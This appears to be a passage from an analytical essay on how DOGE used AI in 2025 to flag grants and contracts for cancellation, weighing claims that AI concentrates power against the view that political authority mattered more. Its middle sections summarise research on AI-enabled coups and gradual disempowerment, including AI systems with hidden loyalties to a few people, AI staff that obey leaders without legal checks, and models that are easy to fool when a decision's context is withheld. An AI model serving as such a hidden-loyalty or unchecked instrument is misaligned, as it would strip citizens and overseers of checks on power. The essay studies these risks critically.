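Reports of AI use at other agencies are mostly about data analysis, office work or plans. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that DOGE had begun running sensitive government data, some of it from the Education Department, through AI programs to look for spending to cut. An official who was following DOGE's work told the newspaper that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". That is one anonymous official's view, and the report does not establish which cuts, if any, resulted from the analysis. Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders discussed the report that February in an Atlantic essay, republished on Schneier on Security as *AI and Civil Service Purges*.

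GSA introduced a chatbot for its employees in March 2025. According to WIRED, it was meant for tasks such as drafting emails and summarizing text. The chatbot reflects DOGE's ambitions for AI, but nobody has shown that it was used to choose which contracts or employees to cut. The Department of Health and Human Services used AI in a way closer to what Fox did. WIRED found that the department's official inventory of its AI uses in 2025 included tools for screening grants against Trump's orders on DEI and "gender ideology". The inventory is good evidence that the department used these tools, but not that they caused any particular grant to end.

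Other proposals would have gone further. In March 2025, DOGE proposed consolidating the VA's benefits claims department by relying more on AI, according to documents obtained by ProPublica. DOGE also introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool", which it hoped to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, according to Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025). A model's ability to write reasons could matter more for repealing rules than it did for grants, because an agency must normally publish an explanation for a repeal and respond to public comments.

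### The argument that AI concentrates power

A president who wants to cancel thousands of programs has usually needed help from many officials who know what the programs do, what the law requires and how to end an agreement properly. Those officials can also object, work slowly, leak the plan or resign. If AI could do their work, the president would need fewer of them, and their objections would have less effect.

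Schneier and Sanders applied this argument to DOGE within a month of its creation. They compared the civil service to ballast because its size and continuity slow any change of course. A new president's order often has little effect until it changes what officials do, and replacing tens of thousands of them is a huge undertaking. If AI did their work, a leader could revise a single prompt to turn a welfare program against one group or direct immigration agents toward another. Schneier and Sanders also pointed out that no law settles every case, so some discretion always remains. Many officials now share that discretion, and most of them stay in their jobs after the president leaves office.

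Two papers from early 2025 make the general argument without discussing DOGE. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people as well as they do partly because of elections, but at least as much because they depend on them. States need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law. Even a dictator needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order or let the government fall. The paper compares a future state run by AI to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and tend to respond to them less.

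Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without anyone seizing power. Governments would adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster, because rival states have it, and because it gives leaders more control. Unlike human officials, an AI system under proper control would not build its own power base or resist on grounds of conscience. Elections and oversight boards might survive, but politicians would rely on AI to find out what the law is, and the boards might need more AI to understand what they were overseeing. In the worst case, people would lose all ability to influence the state.

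*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could make a deliberate seizure of power easier. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve an institution. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The first is closest to what worried DOGE's critics. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a popular president deploys AI across the executive branch with only minimal checks that it obeys the law.

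Davidson and colleagues call people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. However, their argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and public administration, which they stress is far beyond the AI of April 2025. The model that gave $34 million as the value of 1,100 different contracts was well below that level.

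Other critics of DOGE focused on the authority people give to machines. Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* calls DOGE's use of AI "political offloading", which means presenting a political result as analysis instead of winning the argument for it. A later Tech Policy Press article, *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of Administrative Error*, predicted that the concentration of power Musk had begun would continue less visibly after he left.

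### The case that AI mattered little

The cuts at NSF and the Energy Department support a simpler explanation, that small teams could do so much because they had political authority. Fox and Cavanaugh got their way at the NEH because its acting chairman believed the decision was theirs, and ChatGPT had nothing to do with that belief. Schneier and Sanders, who had warned about AI and the civil service in February, took a similar view of DOGE's record in their September essay. They wrote that the problem was "the aims of the people behind" the machines, and found that DOGE had saved little money and had few successful examples of automation.

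The technology was also poor. Coglianese told ProPublica that he did not think off-the-shelf language models were very reliable for a task as complex as the VA review. Jaquith went further and called AI "absolutely the wrong tool", because its answers look convincing but are often wrong. On this view, a small team that replaces experts with a weak model looks powerful for a few months but then loses in court, because its opponents can use the model's mistakes against it, as they did against the government in the NEH case.

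The courts have also reversed many of the cuts. McMahon's judgment permanently barred the government from enforcing the NEH terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the administration's appeal against orders to restore roughly $1 billion in University of California research grants, LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reported. Both outcomes are evidence that the government can still be held to account.

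Some scholars also doubt the longer-term scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the idea of gradual disempowerment, including the version by Kulveit and colleagues. It says one account in this literature imagines a society that hands its decisions to AI and never challenges the systems. The NEH grantees sued within six weeks of losing their money, but they were challenging the terminations and did not know that ChatGPT was involved. The use of a model can therefore go unchallenged for months even when people challenge its results.

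There is also a democratic argument for reducing career staff's power to slow a new policy. Voters elect the president but not an agency's career staff, who can frustrate an election by delaying a lawful policy. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could in theory help new leaders carry out their voters' wishes more quickly. Cavanaugh gave a cruder version of this argument when he explained why DOGE rushed. The argument is harder to apply to the NEH case because Congress had given the power over grants to someone else, so the officials and the law were holding back a policy that two DOGE employees had no right to carry out.

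### Careful use of AI in public spending

Before DOGE, the Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 government AI applications in development, including damage assessment after disasters and a search for fraudulent bills in the large public health insurance programs. People can check the results of these tasks. An inspector can visit the house, and an investigator can ask whether the patient received the treatment. There is no comparable way to check whether a contract is "multiple layers removed" from care.

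In their defense of government AI, Schneier and Sanders propose other uses. A model could do the first review of documents in disability claims to help shorten the backlog. They say 30,000 people die each year while waiting for a decision. AI could also translate government services or take over routine paperwork for immigration judges. They think it suits the dull work of finding outdated or duplicate laws, which people in Ireland have done by hand. They would require each agency to disclose how it uses AI, as Canada does, and want independent inspectors with legal powers to enforce the rules.

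Lavingia and the VA's press secretary both defended the attempt to review all of the department's contracts. That aim is hard to fault, and no department can have its best experts read every contract each year. If a model found contracts with different prices for the same service, or contracts for services nobody had used for months, those experts could review them first.

The benefits depend on what happens after the model flags something. A model that first reviews disability claims could send strong cases to quick approval and all others to a person, so its mistakes would delay some claims but would not deny anyone a benefit. A tool that flags items for cancellation has the opposite default. Schneier and Sanders have warned about prompts that redirect a welfare program and have also recommended AI for disability claims. These positions are consistent because the same software can be safe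 or dangerous depending on who may change the prompt and whether anyone outside the agency finds out.

### Which parts of the power argument the cases support

The 2025 cases support the claim that a model can supply a reason for every item with little effort. One person obtained more than a thousand written judgments in at most a few days, and the people who used them did not care about their quality. Using a model removes a practical obstacle, because officials who wrote each reason themselves would have had to look at each grant, and some would have noticed that they had nothing to write.

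The cases also modestly support the claim about refusal. Fox's main question didn't reveal that a "Yes" could cost a scholar a year's income, so ChatGPT had no reason to object. An NEH employee asked to mark the same 1,162 grants in March 2025 would have known what the marks were for. Davidson and colleagues mention in passing that AI systems tend to have less context than people and are easier to fool. Splitting a decision into a thousand small questions is an effective way to withhold that context, whether or not anyone intends to.

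There is much less support for the claim that AI replaced officials' expertise. It produced text in the form of an expert's opinion, and DOGE treated that as sufficient. This worked at the NEH because Fox and Cavanaugh did not want expert judgment. The VA still needed people who knew the contracts, because its hospitals would notice a missing service. Those people had forced the department's leaders to retreat in February, and by Lavingia's account they later ignored his list. Contracting officials also had to process the terminations. Lavingia's program had not reduced the ballast that Schneier and Sanders described.

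To the extent that DOGE bypassed officials at the NEH, ordinary software helped more than AI did. DOGE staff could email one form letter to more than a thousand grantees without involving the agency's grant officers. NEH staff also had no established procedure for mass terminations to insist on, because the agency had rarely terminated grants. According to McMahon, Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades, all because the grantee had broken the terms.

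The charge of "political offloading" fits these cases poorly. Using AI can give a decision more authority only if people know it was used, and Fox told neither McDonald nor the grantees. The government first cited ChatGPT in court, to escape blame. At the VA, officials stressed that people made the decisions. Any authority DOGE borrowed came from McDonald's signature.

As for lasting concentration of power, the temporary organization has ended and the NEH grantees have won, at least for now, but it took thirteen months to overturn three weeks' work. Even without AI, a small team that can act at several agencies in a month will move faster than courts that need a year for each. AI could widen that gap by letting the same few people cover more agencies at once. In 2025 it probably did so only slightly, because the Small Agencies Team spent much more of its time at the NEH waiting for McDonald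 than reading grants.

Political authority therefore explains most of what DOGE achieved. This does not refute the longer-term argument made by Kulveit et al. and Davidson et al., which is about what happens when AI can do officials' work well. A president with both authority and AI capable of replacing reluctant staff would be in a stronger position than one with authority alone.

### Whether the model had to learn on the job

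None of the steps that worked in 2025 needed a model that learns from experience. A static model can label documents and write reasons from the start. Its inability to learn from corrections made the results worse, but Fox and Cavanaugh used them anyway.

Much of what experienced officials know is unwritten, so they would be harder to replace with an AI model that could not learn on the job. Good records, access to current databases and notes from earlier cases could make up for part of this, and an agency could also switch to a newly trained model every few months. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Davidson and colleagues make continuous learning a condition of their arguments.

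A leader who mainly wants obedience is better served by a model that doesn't learn than by people, who change their minds as they see more of an institution. Lavingia, for example, came to find the government less inefficient than he had expected. The model he used could have processed all 90,000 contracts without any similar change.
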